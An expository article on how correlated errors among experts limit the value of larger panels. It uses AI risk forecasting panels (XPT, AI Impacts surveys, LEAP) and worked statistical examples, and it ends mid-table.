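# Panel size and correlated judgment among AI risk experts

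## What does it mean for experts' judgments to be correlated?

Many published estimates of the risk from advanced artificial intelligence come from panels of experts. A panel is the group of people whose judgments a researcher collects on a common set of questions. Elicitation is the structured procedure for collecting these judgments, usually as probabilities or ranges. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods in the field, describes the standard version as a survey in which AI researchers and related experts give probabilities or dates for milestones. The organisers then publish the median or average answer.

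The usual reason for asking many people instead of one is that individual mistakes tend to cancel in the average. But Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) note in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that this "wisdom of the crowd" effect, as typically specified, assumes independent and unbiased judgments. If panel members make the same mistakes, the average keeps those mistakes, however large the panel is.

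Suppose ten people who work on AI each estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and all ten answers fall between 8% and 12%. How much evidence this provides depends on how they reached their answers. If they worked separately, for example with one studying how governments handled earlier dangerous technologies, another testing current models for deceptive behaviour, and a third looking at how fast capabilities were growing, their answers would be close to ten pieces of evidence. If they all read the same essay a few years ago and each adjusted its 10% figure by a point or two, the essay is the only piece of evidence. The ten estimates could be identical in both cases, so a reader can't tell from the estimates alone which one happened.

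### Shared and private error

Here, an error is a person's estimate minus the true value. Suppose five people forecast an AI system's score on a test next year as 48, 55, 60, 65 and 72. If the true score is 40, their errors are +8, +15, +20, +25 and +32.

Each of those errors has two parts. The five forecasts are 20 points too high on average, which is the shared error. The rest of each forecaster's error (−12, −5, 0, +5 or +12) is private error. Averaging the five forecasts cancels the private errors and leaves 60, which is still 20 points too high. The median is also 60, and adding a thousand more forecasters with the same 20-point bias would not remove that bias.

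(The example is rigged so that the private errors cancel exactly. In a real panel of five they cancel only roughly, so some of the average's error may be bad luck that a larger panel would have smoothed out. Shared error is the part that stays however large the panel gets.)

Squaring the errors gives a tidy piece of bookkeeping. For any panel on any one question,

$$\text{average squared error of the members} = (\text{error of the panel's average})^2 + \text{spread}$$

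where the spread is the variance of the members' estimates around the panel's own average. In the example the members' average squared error is 467.6, which is 400 plus 67.6. Averaging gets rid of the 67.6 and cannot touch the 400.

Panel members can share an error even if they have never met or copied one another, and the organisers can introduce it by accident. When Murphy and colleagues asked their panel what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, they showed everyone a historical baseline of 2%. The figure came from an early version of an economics paper; a later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Every forecaster who scaled up from the 2% baseline would have started too low. It is hard to know how much this moved the answers, but averaging them would not remove the effect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario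 Analysis* lists two sources of shared error that are more general. Respondents may be unusually optimistic about their own field, and the wording of a question can shift the results substantially.

### Error correlation

The error correlation, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), measures how far two members' errors move together. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. To compute it for two people, A and B, multiply their errors on each question, average the products over all the questions, and divide by the typical size of the errors:

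$$\rho = \frac{\text{mean}(e_A \, e_B)}{\sqrt{\text{mean}(e_A^2)\,\text{mean}(e_B^2)}}$$

The errors in this formula are distances from the truth, so they include any constant bias. The ordinary correlation coefficient first subtracts each person's average error, which removes that bias.

Suppose two forecasters, A and B, answer four questions. A's errors are +22, +18, +22 and +18, and B's are +21, +21, +19 and +19, so both are always about 20 points too high. The ordinary correlation coefficient is exactly zero because their small variations around 20 are unrelated. By the formula above, ρ is 0.99. This second figure is the useful one for judging whether adding B to the panel improves on A alone, because B makes the same 20-point error.

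One question is not enough to estimate a correlation, but the same arithmetic on the five test-score forecasts points to a positive one. The average product of two different members' errors is 383.1 and the average squared error is 467.6, so the ratio of the first to the second is 0.82. The effective number of experts, calculated from ρ and the panel's size, is the number of independent people whose average would be as accurate as the panel's.

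### Why agreement is a different thing

The five forecasters with a ρ of 0.82 disagreed with each other, giving answers from 48 to 72, but all five answers were too high.

Disagreement and shared error vary separately, and all four combinations are possible. Here are four invented panels, each forecasting a score whose true value is 40:

| Panel | Estimates | Average | Spread | Error of the average |
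|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered, on target | 28, 35, 40, 45, 52 | 40 | 67.6 | 0 |
| Scattered, off target | 48, 55, 60, 65, 72 | 60 | 67.6 | +20 |
| Close together, on target | 38, 39, 40, 41, 42 | 40 | 2 | 0 |
| Close together, off target | 58, 59, 60, 61, 62 | 60 | 2 | +20 |

Before the result is in, a reader has every column except the last. The two scattered panels have the same spread, and so do the two close ones, so the spread carries no information about the last column. To draw a conclusion from the spread, a reader would also need to know how the members reached their answers. People often draw one without knowing this. Some take a narrow range of answers as a sign that the experts must be right. Others take it as a sign of groupthink, and find a wide range reassuring because it looks like independent thinking. But five people can land within a point or two of 40 because each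 of them worked separately and did the job well.

Correlated errors are different from correlated estimates. If ten competent meteorologists estimate the chance of rain on each of the next hundred days, their estimates will rise and fall together, mostly because the weather changes and they are good at predicting it. Correlation is a problem when they make the same errors, such as all failing to predict the same storm.

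### When the true value is out of reach

The true value of a test score eventually becomes known, so estimates can be compared with it. Most questions about AI catastrophe concern yes-or-no events, for which this comparison is more awkward. Once the outcome is known, the true value is 1 or 0, and every probability in between errs in the same direction. If the event happens, estimates of 5% and 90% were both too low.

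Part of any measured error correlation (ρ) comes from bad luck that no forecaster could have avoided, so a high ρ is not automatically a criticism of the panel. If ten people each give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors will be identical on every toss and ρ will be 1, though none of them has reasoned badly. Ideally, one would compare the panel's answers with the probability that a perfect reasoner would have given on the evidence available at the time, but nobody can observe that probability.

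A question about 2100 has no outcome yet to compare experts' judgments with, so evidence about error correlation has to come from resolved questions (those whose answers are now known), other fields where experts have a long record, or the sources and assumptions that panel members share. All of this evidence is indirect, so an estimate of ρ for AI catastrophe will always involve some extrapolation.

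### The main AI panels

Most of the material on AI experts comes from four panels or series of panels. They differ a lot in size and in whether the members talked to each other before giving their final answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June through October 2022. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and engineered or natural disease, and answered dozens of related shorter-range questions. The 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reverses these two counts, but the experts by field add up to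 80: 32 in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate. So fewer than one in five participants were AI experts, and "the XPT experts" can mean rather different people depending on the question.

The tournament's design encouraged participants to influence one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, describe four months of discussion in which participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The final forecasts are therefore not 169 separate attempts at the problem, whatever effect the discussion had. The XPT is still unusually useful for studying error because it mixed long-range questions with ones that resolve soon. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions now have known outcomes.

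In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much smaller follow-up, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It had 22 participants, 11 sceptical of AI risk (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 concerned about it (all domain experts). Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They also looked for "cruxes", short-range questions whose answers would do most to change their minds. The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap between the two sides doesn't measure how divided experts are in general.

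The largest panels by far are the surveys of AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. They ask people who publish at leading AI venues when AI will reach human-level capabilities, how fast progress will be, and how good or bad the consequences may be. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists earlier surveys with 352 participants in 2016 and 738 in 2022. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 20,066 addresses and got 2,778 responses, or 15% of the addresses that worked. The next survey went out in December 2024, but its results appeared only in September 2026. For that survey, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after the researchers removed people they had invited by mistake.

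These are questionnaires, without the months of debate that the XPT involved, so they avoid one source of shared error but not others, such as question wording. AI Impacts took some precautions against wording effects. According to its *FAQ* on methodology, everyone who completed the 2023 survey was asked about extinction-like outcomes in two different ways, with four exact wordings used across the sample.

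In its current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute plans to survey the same people every month for at least three years. The panel began in June 2025. In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported that it had 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and AI policy. Sixty of the 67 superforecasters the institute invited also take part, as does a sample of the general public. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers the fourth wave in late 2025, gives no newer headcount.

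LEAP members forecast AI's capabilities, adoption and social effects, on questions that resolve from the end of 2025 onwards. For many quantities they give a range as well as a central estimate, and the institute ties part of their pay to accuracy. Once results are out, members can compare their forecasts with other participants', so answers in later waves may be less independent than those in the first.

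One LEAP question needs separate handling because its "true value" is the panel's own later opinion. The question describes slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and panelists forecast which one they themselves will say they are in when 2030 comes. The institute reworded its write-up to make this plain after a reader's criticism, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*. If the members misjudge the state of AI in 2030 in the same way that they misjudge it now, their forecasts will count as accurate.

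## How much does each additional expert add?

A second expert can make a panel's average much more accurate, but a hundredth usually adds almost nothing. How quickly the gains shrink depends on ρ, the correlation between the experts' errors.

### The error of an average

Let $e_1, e_2, \dots, e_n$ be the errors of n equally accurate experts on one question, and let $s^2$ be the average squared error of any one of them over many questions. (Statisticians call this the error variance and usually assume that the experts have no constant bias. Here, any such bias counts towards both $s^2$ and ρ.) Suppose every pair of experts has the same ρ. Then, by the definition of ρ, the product of two different experts' errors averages $\rho s^2$.

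The panel's average misses the truth by the average of the members' errors, so its squared error is

$$\left(\frac{e_1+e_2+\dots+e_n}{n}\right)^2$$

Multiplying out the top of the fraction gives n² products. In n of them an expert's error multiplies itself, and these average $s^2$ each. In the other n(n−1), the errors of two different experts multiply each other, and these average $\rho s^2$ each. Adding everything up and dividing by n² gives

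$$\text{average squared error of the panel's average} = \frac{n s^2 + n(n-1)\rho s^2}{n^2} = \frac{s^2\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}{n}$$

The formula matches the five test-score forecasts from earlier. Given their average squared error of 467.6 and ρ of 0.82, it returns 400, the square of the panel's 20-point error.

The same expression splits into two parts:

$$\rho s^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)s^2}{n}$$

The first part is the shared error. The second is what remains of the private error, and it is the only part that depends on the panel's size.

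Suppose each expert is typically 20 points off (so $s^2$ is 400) and ρ is 0.5. The average of ten such experts is typically 14.8 points off, and the average of a hundred is 14.2 points off. Adding more experts can't bring the typical error below 14.1. If their errors were unrelated, the typical error would be 6.3 points for ten experts and 2 points for a hundred. So an analyst who treats the hundred correlated experts as independent will report a margin of error about a seventh of the correct size.

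### The effective number and its ceiling

The average of m independent experts has an average squared error of $s^2/m$. To find how many independent experts the panel is worth, set this equal to the panel's own figure and solve for m:

$$\frac{s^2}{m} = \frac{s^2\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The effective number of experts is m. If ρ is above zero, the 1 in the denominator matters less as n grows, and m approaches but never reaches 1/ρ.

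| Panel size (n) | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 1.82 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 4.81 | 1.98 | 1.25 |
| Ceiling (1/ρ) | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

If the correlation between experts' judgments (ρ) is 0.5, ten experts are equivalent to 1.82 independent ones and a hundred are equivalent to 1.98, so the last ninety add only 0.16. A panel reaches 90% of its ceiling with 36 members if ρ is 0.2, nine if ρ is 0.5, and three if ρ is 0.8.

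Even small correlations greatly reduce the effective number of experts. With a hundred experts, a ρ of just 0.01 cuts the effective number to about 50, and a ρ of 0.05 cuts it to about 17, because a hundred people form 4,950 pairs and a little shared error in every pair adds up. When ρ is high, its exact value hardly matters. At either 0.7 or 0.9, a hundred experts count as only one to one and a half independent experts.

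The standard treatment is Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). They concentrated on errors that follow a joint normal distribution, meaning a bell curve for each source plus a correlation for each pair. They showed that a set of dependent sources provides the same information as some smaller number of independent ones, and derived upper bounds on the set's precision (one divided by the error variance), which they described as "remarkably low".

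When sources are dependent, the value of each further source to someone making a decision can fall very quickly. Even an unlimited supply of such sources can be worth much less than perfect information, meaning learning the true answer before deciding.

To illustrate the value result, suppose someone must commit to a number and will lose £1 for every squared point of error. Each available expert has an $s^2$ of 400, and ρ is 0.5. Relying on one expert costs £400 on average. Averaging in a second saves £100 and a third saves another £33, but the tenth saves only £2.22. With ten experts the expected loss is £220. Ninety more would together reduce it by £18, while perfect information would eliminate it.

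Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, called Clemen and Winkler's answer surprising and offered a geometrical explanation based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far apart two points are relative to how widely the data scatter in that direction. A plot for two experts can illustrate the geometry. Suppose the experts have no constant biases and make many separate attempts at a question whose answer is 40. Each attempt is a dot, with one expert's estimate on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. Independent errors produce a round cloud of dots, whereas correlated errors stretch the cloud into a cigar along the diagonal, because the two experts tend to be too high together and too low together.

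Now suppose the true answer was 50 instead. Both experts' estimates would rise by ten on average, which moves the whole cloud along the same diagonal. The cloud is already long in that direction, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and a single dot is only weak evidence of which one it came from. Each extra expert adds a dimension to the picture. The shift gets longer with each one, but the cloud gets longer almost as fast. The square of the ratio of the shift to the cloud's length is proportional to n/(1+(n−1)ρ).

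Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, show that Clemen and Winkler's result is essentially equivalent to one that Robin Hogarth had derived in 1978 from the theory of psychological tests. The two values of ρ aren't interchangeable, though, because Hogarth's version uses correlations between the experts' estimates rather than between their errors. There is some evidence that real panels follow this curve. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989), a review with more than 200 entries, describes a test on advertising forecasts by executives, managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine, in which Hogarth's model was an excellent approximation. The review also cites a 1978 study by Libby and Blashfield in which most of the improvement in accuracy came from the first two or three forecasts.

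The same review reports an application of Clemen and Winkler's method to forecasts of gross national product. For the current quarter, one forecast from an economic model was worth obtaining in addition to a simple trend extrapolation, but a second did not appear to be.

### When some experts are better than others

So far every expert has been equally accurate, so the plain average has been the obvious way to combine them. Winkler's 1981 model, in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, allows for dependence between experts when merging their probability distributions into one. With normal errors and no other information, the centre of the merged distribution is a weighted average of the experts' estimates. For two experts, A and B, with typical errors $s_A$ and $s_B$ and no constant bias, the weight on B is

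$$w_B = \frac{s_A^2 - \rho s_A s_B}{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho s_A s_B}$$

and A gets the rest. If B is the less accurate of the two, B's weight falls below zero as soon as ρ is greater than $s_A/s_B$.

Suppose A is typically 10 points off, B is typically 20 points off, and ρ is 0.8. The formula gives B a weight of −1/3 and A a weight of 4/3. If A estimates 50 and B estimates 62, the best combined estimate is 46, which is lower than either expert's estimate.

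This follows from how the errors move together. B tends to make the same mistakes as A, but larger. Here, when A is 10 points too high, B is on average 16 points too high. So when B's estimate is well above A's, the most likely explanation is that something has pushed both up, and A's estimate should be lowered. Using B to correct A in this way reduces the typical error from A's 10 points to 8.9. A plain average of the two raises it to 14.3, so adding B to a panel consisting only of A makes the panel's average less accurate.

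Bates and Granger, whose 1969 article is usually taken as the start of modern work on combining forecasts, argued that negative weights were anomalous. In theory they are not, but there is a good practical reason to distrust them, which is that someone has to estimate ρ. Consider two experts who are nearly equally accurate, with typical errors of 10 and 11 points:

| ρ | Weight on A | Weight on B |
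|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 1.38 | −0.38 |
| 0.98 | 2.44 | −1.44 |

If the true ρ is 0.95 and the analyst estimates it from thirty resolved questions, the estimate could easily fall anywhere from about 0.90 to 0.98. The weight on B could then be slightly positive or hugely negative, because the formula divides by the average squared difference between the two experts' errors. When their errors are almost identical, that average is very small, which magnifies any mistake in the numerator.

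Misjudging ρ can make the weighted average less accurate than a plain one. If the analyst settles on 0.98 and ρ is really 0.90, the resulting weights produce a typical error of 12.3 points, compared with 10.2 for a plain average. The potential gain is small, since even perfect weights at a ρ of 0.95 improve on A alone by only about a tenth of a point.

Larger panels make this worse. The 80 experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament form 3,160 pairs, but the tournament has only 38 resolved questions. The many-expert version of the formula requires inverting the matrix of estimated variances and covariances. That matrix has no inverse when there are fewer questions than experts, so the formula can't be used.

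According to Clemen's review, Newbold and Granger found in 1974 that weighted averages based on estimated correlations performed poorly, and concluded that forecasters should ignore correlations when setting weights. Winkler and Makridakis reached the same conclusion in 1983. In a 1984 simulation of two forecasts, Bunn and Topping found that assuming independence improved the combined forecast when there were fewer than about 30 past observations, the correlation was positive and the two forecasts were about equally accurate. Most expert panels broadly meet these conditions.

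It would be a mistake to conclude from this that correlations can be ignored altogether. They may be safe to ignore when choosing weights for an average, but they still determine how accurate that average is. And some methods do not average at all. Kahn (2004), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, treats each expert's probability as a piece of evidence and adds the pieces up. The unit of evidence is the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an event divided by the probability that it won't happen. For equally good experts, n of them supply n/(1+(n−1)ρ) times as much evidence as one, with the same ceiling of 1/ρ. (Kahn's ρ is the correlation between the experts' log-odds once the outcome is fixed.)

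Suppose two experts both started from 50% and now put an event at 70% and 80%. Both are well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. If ρ is 0.95, Kahn's rule combines their estimates into 76%, close to their average. If ρ is 0, it gives 90%, because each expert has added new evidence that the event is likely. In this example, a wrong ρ changes the panel's answer as well as its margin of error.

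Kahn tested this on simulated panels of up to ten experts, with ρ set at 0, 0.2 and 0.5. A rule that assumed independence did as well as the best method when ρ was 0, but its scores dropped steeply as ρ and the number of experts rose. The plain average of the probabilities was not extreme enough when ρ was low, but it did about as well as any other method when ρ was 0.5.

### What a panel knows and what its average contains

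The ceiling of 1/ρ applies to the information in the average of the members' answers, which can be much less than what the panel knows.

Zeckhauser (1971), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, considered two investigators who sample the same population, one taking 30 observations and the other 40. Ten observations appear in both samples, but nobody can tell which ten, and each investigator reports only an average. Between them they hold 60 distinct observations, but the best combination of the two averages is only as informative as about 54.5 distinct observations, because the duplicates can't be picked out and counted once.

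Clemen (1987), in an article also called *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied the same problem for experts whose opinions depend on one another because they share information. The loss grows quickly as panel size and overlap increase. For example, ten experts might estimate the same quantity, each reporting the average of 100 equally good observations. All ten share 80 of these observations, and each expert has another 20 that none of the others have.

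Any two of these experts share 80 of their 100 observations, so their ρ is 0.8. The effective number for ten experts is 10/8.2, or about 1.22. Each expert's report is worth 100 observations, so the panel's average is worth about 122. But together the ten experts have 280 different observations, 80 shared and 200 private.

Averaging discards more than half of the panel's information. Each shared observation enters the average ten times, once through each expert, while each private observation enters only once. The 80 shared observations therefore carry 80% of the weight, though they are only 29% of the evidence. A panel of a thousand such experts would hold 20,080 observations, but its average would be slightly less informative than 125 observations.

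Changing the weights would not improve the combined estimate, because the ten experts are interchangeable and equal weights are already the best available. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* calls a method of combining predictions efficient if it uses all the information in those predictions without distorting it. The plain average of these ten reports is efficient in this sense. The information was lost earlier, when each expert reduced 100 observations to one number.

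The organisers could recover it if they also knew the average of the shared observations. If the 80 shared observations average 50 and the ten experts' reports average 52, the private observations must average 60, because each report is four parts shared evidence and one part private evidence. Weighting all 280 observations equally then gives 57.1, well above the panel's average of 52, because the shared evidence had pulled every report down. This calculation in effect gives the shared evidence a negative weight, for the same reason that expert B got one. Several elicitation methods try to recover private information in a similar way.

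A real panel with a ρ of 0.8 may not resemble this example, because different kinds of shared error can produce the same ρ. If the members share 80 sound observations and each also knows something the others don't, a better procedure could extract much more from them. It could extract little more if they share a mistaken premise and have little private evidence.

### Where the assumptions matter

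The effective number compares a panel's accuracy with that of its individual members, so it doesn't measure how accurate the panel is. Suppose ten experts each have a shared error variance of 200 and a private error variance of 200. Their ρ is 0.5, they count as 1.82 experts, and their average has a squared error of 220. If training then cuts the private variance to 50, the squared error of the average falls to 205. But ρ rises to 0.8 and the effective number drops to 1.22, because each expert is now much more accurate and has less to gain from the others.

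The formula for the plain average still works when members differ in accuracy or some pairs are more correlated than others, so long as $s^2$ is the members' average squared error and ρ is the average product of two different members' errors divided by that $s^2$. The result is then measured in experts of the panel's average quality. For example, if A and B have typical errors of 10 and 20 points and an error correlation of 0.8, their average is worth 1.22 experts of their average quality but only 0.49 of an expert as accurate as A. Uneven correlations also make the ceiling depend on who joins. If a panel has recruited from one circle and then starts recruiting from another, its average ρ falls and its ceiling rises, so panels made of several groups can gain more from additional members than the calculations above suggest.

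The derivation of the effective number doesn't require errors to be normally distributed, only that squared errors have a finite average. Winkler's weights and Clemen and Winkler's results on precision depend more heavily on normality. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) reports that when expert panels answer questions with known answers, their percentage errors are "very fat tailed", meaning that enormous misses are far more common than under a normal distribution. Averages then stabilize slowly or not at all as experts are added, because one wild estimate can outweigh dozens of sensible ones.

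In Cooke's data, having more experts improved statistical accuracy (how well the stated ranges match where the true values fall) but made the average percentage error worse. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, under which adding an equally good expert never makes the estimate worse. The problem should be most serious for open-ended quantities such as dates or growth rates, where an estimate can be wrong by a factor of a thousand, while a probability can't be off by more than 100 percentage points. Taking the median offers some protection against wild estimates.

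The most demanding assumption is that we know ρ. A panel of a hundred has 17 effective experts if ρ is 0.05, but only five if it is 0.2. Finding out which value is right requires questions on which the experts' answers can be compared with the truth, because algebra alone can't determine it.

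## How correlated are experts in fields where the answers are known?

Roger Cooke and colleagues at Delft University of Technology have organised expert panels on subjects ranging from the spread of radioactive material to Dutch office rents. Each expert answers the panel's main questions and a set of calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Comparing the experts' errors on the calibration questions shows how correlated those errors are.

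### Above or below the truth

Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, measured the correlation between experts using only the direction of their errors, not the size. For each quantity, an expert gives a median, a value that the expert thinks the truth is equally likely to be above or below. Kallen and Cooke replaced every median above the true value with +1 and every other median with −1, then calculated the correlation between these scores for each pair of experts.

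The panel they tabulate in full comes from a nuclear safety study in which eight experts answered 23 calibration questions about how released material disperses. All 28 pairs of experts had positive correlations, ranging from 0.23 to 0.76 and averaging about 0.55. On ten of the 23 questions, all the experts erred in the same direction (too low on eight, too high on two). If they had erred independently, each with the same overall tendency to guess low, we would expect this on fewer than one of the 23 questions. A second panel, of five investment managers forecasting office rents, had an average correlation of 0.32 over 16 questions.

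These figures aren't quite ρ. Kallen and Cooke used the ordinary correlation coefficient, which ignores constant bias, and all eight nuclear experts were too low more often than too high. This turns out not to matter much, since the formula that includes bias gives 0.56 for the same +1s and −1s. Ignoring the size of each miss probably matters more. If errors follow a joint normal distribution centred on the truth, the correlation between their signs is

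$$r_{\text{sign}} = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$$

so a sign correlation of 0.55 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.76, and 0.32 to about 0.48. Real errors have fatter tails than that, so the conversion is rough, but it suggests that the published figures are on the low side.

Kallen and Cooke also tested 26 panels for independence. They could reject it at the 5% level in only about half, and remarked that many people would have expected stronger dependence. One possible reason is that many panels had too few questions for the test to detect dependence. The test rejected independence in 11 of the 12 panels with at least 15 calibration questions, but in only one of the 14 with fewer.

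Cooke's 2025 analysis covers 40 larger panels, with 698 experts and 586 questions in total. It uses a finer measure, the percentile of each expert's stated distribution at which the true value fell. The correlation between experts on this measure averaged 0.39, so experts tended to err in the same direction on a given question. The correlation between questions averaged only 0.06, so an expert who was unusually high on one question was barely more likely to be unusually high on the next. Experts were much less correlated in whether their 90% ranges contained the true value.

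Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, examined every study in the Delft database and also found that correlations between experts were more common than correlations within one expert's answers. In the studies with between-expert correlations, statistical models that allowed for them forecast better. Wilson and Farrow (2018), in *Combining Judgements from Correlated Experts*, report a similar advantage across 45 studies, but the two works share an author and probably much of their data.

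Researchers can know roughly how correlated a panel is and still combine its answers badly. Kallen and Cooke put the average correlation for the nuclear panel into a copula, a formula that joins separate probability distributions into one. The combined distribution was far narrower than an equally weighted mixture of the experts' distributions, and it matched the true values much worse.

### Economic forecasters

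Macroeconomics has a much longer record. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected quarterly forecasts since 1968, with about 40 participants in each survey since 1990. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, analysed its 219 surveys up to mid-2023. For forecasts one to four quarters ahead, they estimate that the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. They don't subtract each forecaster's average error, so a constant bias affects the correlation, as it does in ρ.

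To see how accuracy changed with the number of forecasters, they drew 30,000 random groups of each size and averaged the squared errors. Converted into typical errors, in percentage points of annualised growth or inflation, their estimates for one quarter ahead are:

| Forecast | One forecaster | Average of 5 | Average of 15 | Average of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 4.31 | 3.95 | 3.89 | 3.87 |
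| Inflation | 1.91 | 1.56 | 1.49 | 1.47 |

Forty economists forecasting growth are therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones, and forty forecasting inflation about 1.7. Diebold and colleagues conclude that five to ten representative forecasters provide most of the benefit. Adding an eleventh forecaster reduces squared error by only 1.8% as much as adding a second, whatever the value of ρ. But these are averages over all possible groups, and a particular group of five can do much better or worse than average.

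Diebold and colleagues explain the much higher correlation for growth by noting that simple models, which predict growth from its own recent past, are hard to beat, whereas inflation is harder to model and forecasters approach it in more varied ways. Among ten forecasters who answered every survey from 2010 to 2019, error covariance was nearly the same for every pair on growth but differed widely between pairs on inflation. The least accurate inflation forecaster had about three times the median error variance.

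Bad luck must also account for some of the correlation. The sample includes the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when growth forecasts made a few months earlier were all wrong for the same reason.

### Why judges who never talk are correlated

Broomell and Budescu built a model of where the correlation between judges comes from. Each judge looks at cues, which are pieces of information such as medical test results or economic indicators. The judge's answer is a weighted average of the cues plus some random noise. No judge sees another's answer or discusses the problem with anyone.

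Experts who share no data can still make correlated judgments. For example, two analysts who have never met might forecast growth, one from employment figures alone and the other from retail sales alone. Both series reflect the state of the same economy, so they are correlated. If that correlation is 0.7 and the analysts make no random mistakes, their forecasts will also have a correlation of 0.7.

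With N cues that are all equally correlated, and two judges who are equally reliable and equally selective, the correlation between the judges is

$$r = \frac{\rho_c + (1-\rho_c)\left[(N-1)\rho_w\sigma_w^2 + \frac{1}{N}\right]}{\left(\rho_c + (1-\rho_c)\left[(N-1)\sigma_w^2 + \frac{1}{N}\right]\right)(1+\delta)}$$

Here ρ_c is the correlation between cues and ρ_w is the correlation between the two judges' weights. σ_w² is the variance of each judge's weights, which is high if a judge relies on only a few cues. δ is the ratio of noise to signal. The correlation between judges rises if the cues are more correlated, if there are more cues, or if the judges weight them more similarly. It falls if each judge is more selective or less reliable.

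The following values come from the formula for eight cues, with each judge's weights running from one for the least important cue to eight for the most important, and δ set at 1/9:

| Judges' weights | Uncorrelated cues | Cues correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Identical | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Even in the top left cell, where the cues are uncorrelated and the judges have unrelated views about which ones matter, the correlation is 0.71, because both judges still average the same eight numbers. Once the cues are correlated at 0.5, the judges' agreement about the weights makes almost no difference. Broomell and Budescu find that the correlation between cues is the strongest influence across most of the plausible range. They also simulated thousands of experts with different weighting habits, and the correlation between judges hardly changed.

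They tested the model on 16 people who played in fantasy baseball leagues. Each judged the worth of unnamed players from four or five statistics, and different groups saw different statistics:

| Group | Number of cues | Correlation between cues | Predicted correlation between judges | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
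| 4 | 5 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The predictions are good, but the test was fairly easy. It used only 25 pairs of judges, and Broomell and Budescu estimated the weights and the noise from the judges' own answers. Correlation among the cues also didn't fully determine correlation among the judges, since group 1 had more strongly correlated cues than group 2 but less strongly correlated judges.

These are correlations between estimates, so they partly reflect the judges' accuracy. If each judge's estimates have a correlation of v with the true values, and their errors are otherwise unrelated, the correlation between the judges should be about v². The baseball judges had an average v of 0.66, which implies a correlation of 0.44, but their actual correlation, r, averaged about 0.75 across the pairs. A standard correction for accuracy, (r − v²)/(1 − v²), reduces this to about 0.56. Most of the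 excess presumably comes from the judges using the same few statistics, which describe a player's worth imperfectly.

Broomell and Budescu report some very high correlations between experts in earlier research: 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. They don't specify whether these are correlations between the experts' estimates or between their errors. If they are between estimates, the error correlations could be a good deal lower.

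### Adding judges, methods or information

An organiser could ask the same expert to answer the question in a different way instead of recruiting another expert. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* (Winkler and Clemen, 2004) compared the two approaches on a task where experts assessed correlations. Both improved the average, with diminishing returns, but adding experts generally helped much more than adding methods, probably because one person's misconceptions affect all their answers, whichever method they use. The biggest improvement came from averaging only the experts who did particularly well individually.

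In Broomell and Budescu's model, too, adding a judge usually improves the average more than adding a cue, if everything else stays the same. A new cue can help as much, but usually only if it is much less correlated with the existing cues.

The larger Delft panels had bigger percentage errors, but different panels answered different questions, so something other than panel size, such as harder subjects, could explain the difference. Diebold and colleagues drew their groups from one pool of forecasters answering the same questions, so their comparison isolates the effect of group size much better.

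Some experts also consistently guess low, as the nuclear panel did. *When are there too many experts?* (Heuff, 2025), a Delft bachelor's thesis, uses data from the Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment to examine how such experts affect a panel and at what point a panel has too many experts.

### From these fields to AI risk

The correlations measured directly against known answers are:

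| Source and subject | Experts | Questions | What is correlated | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
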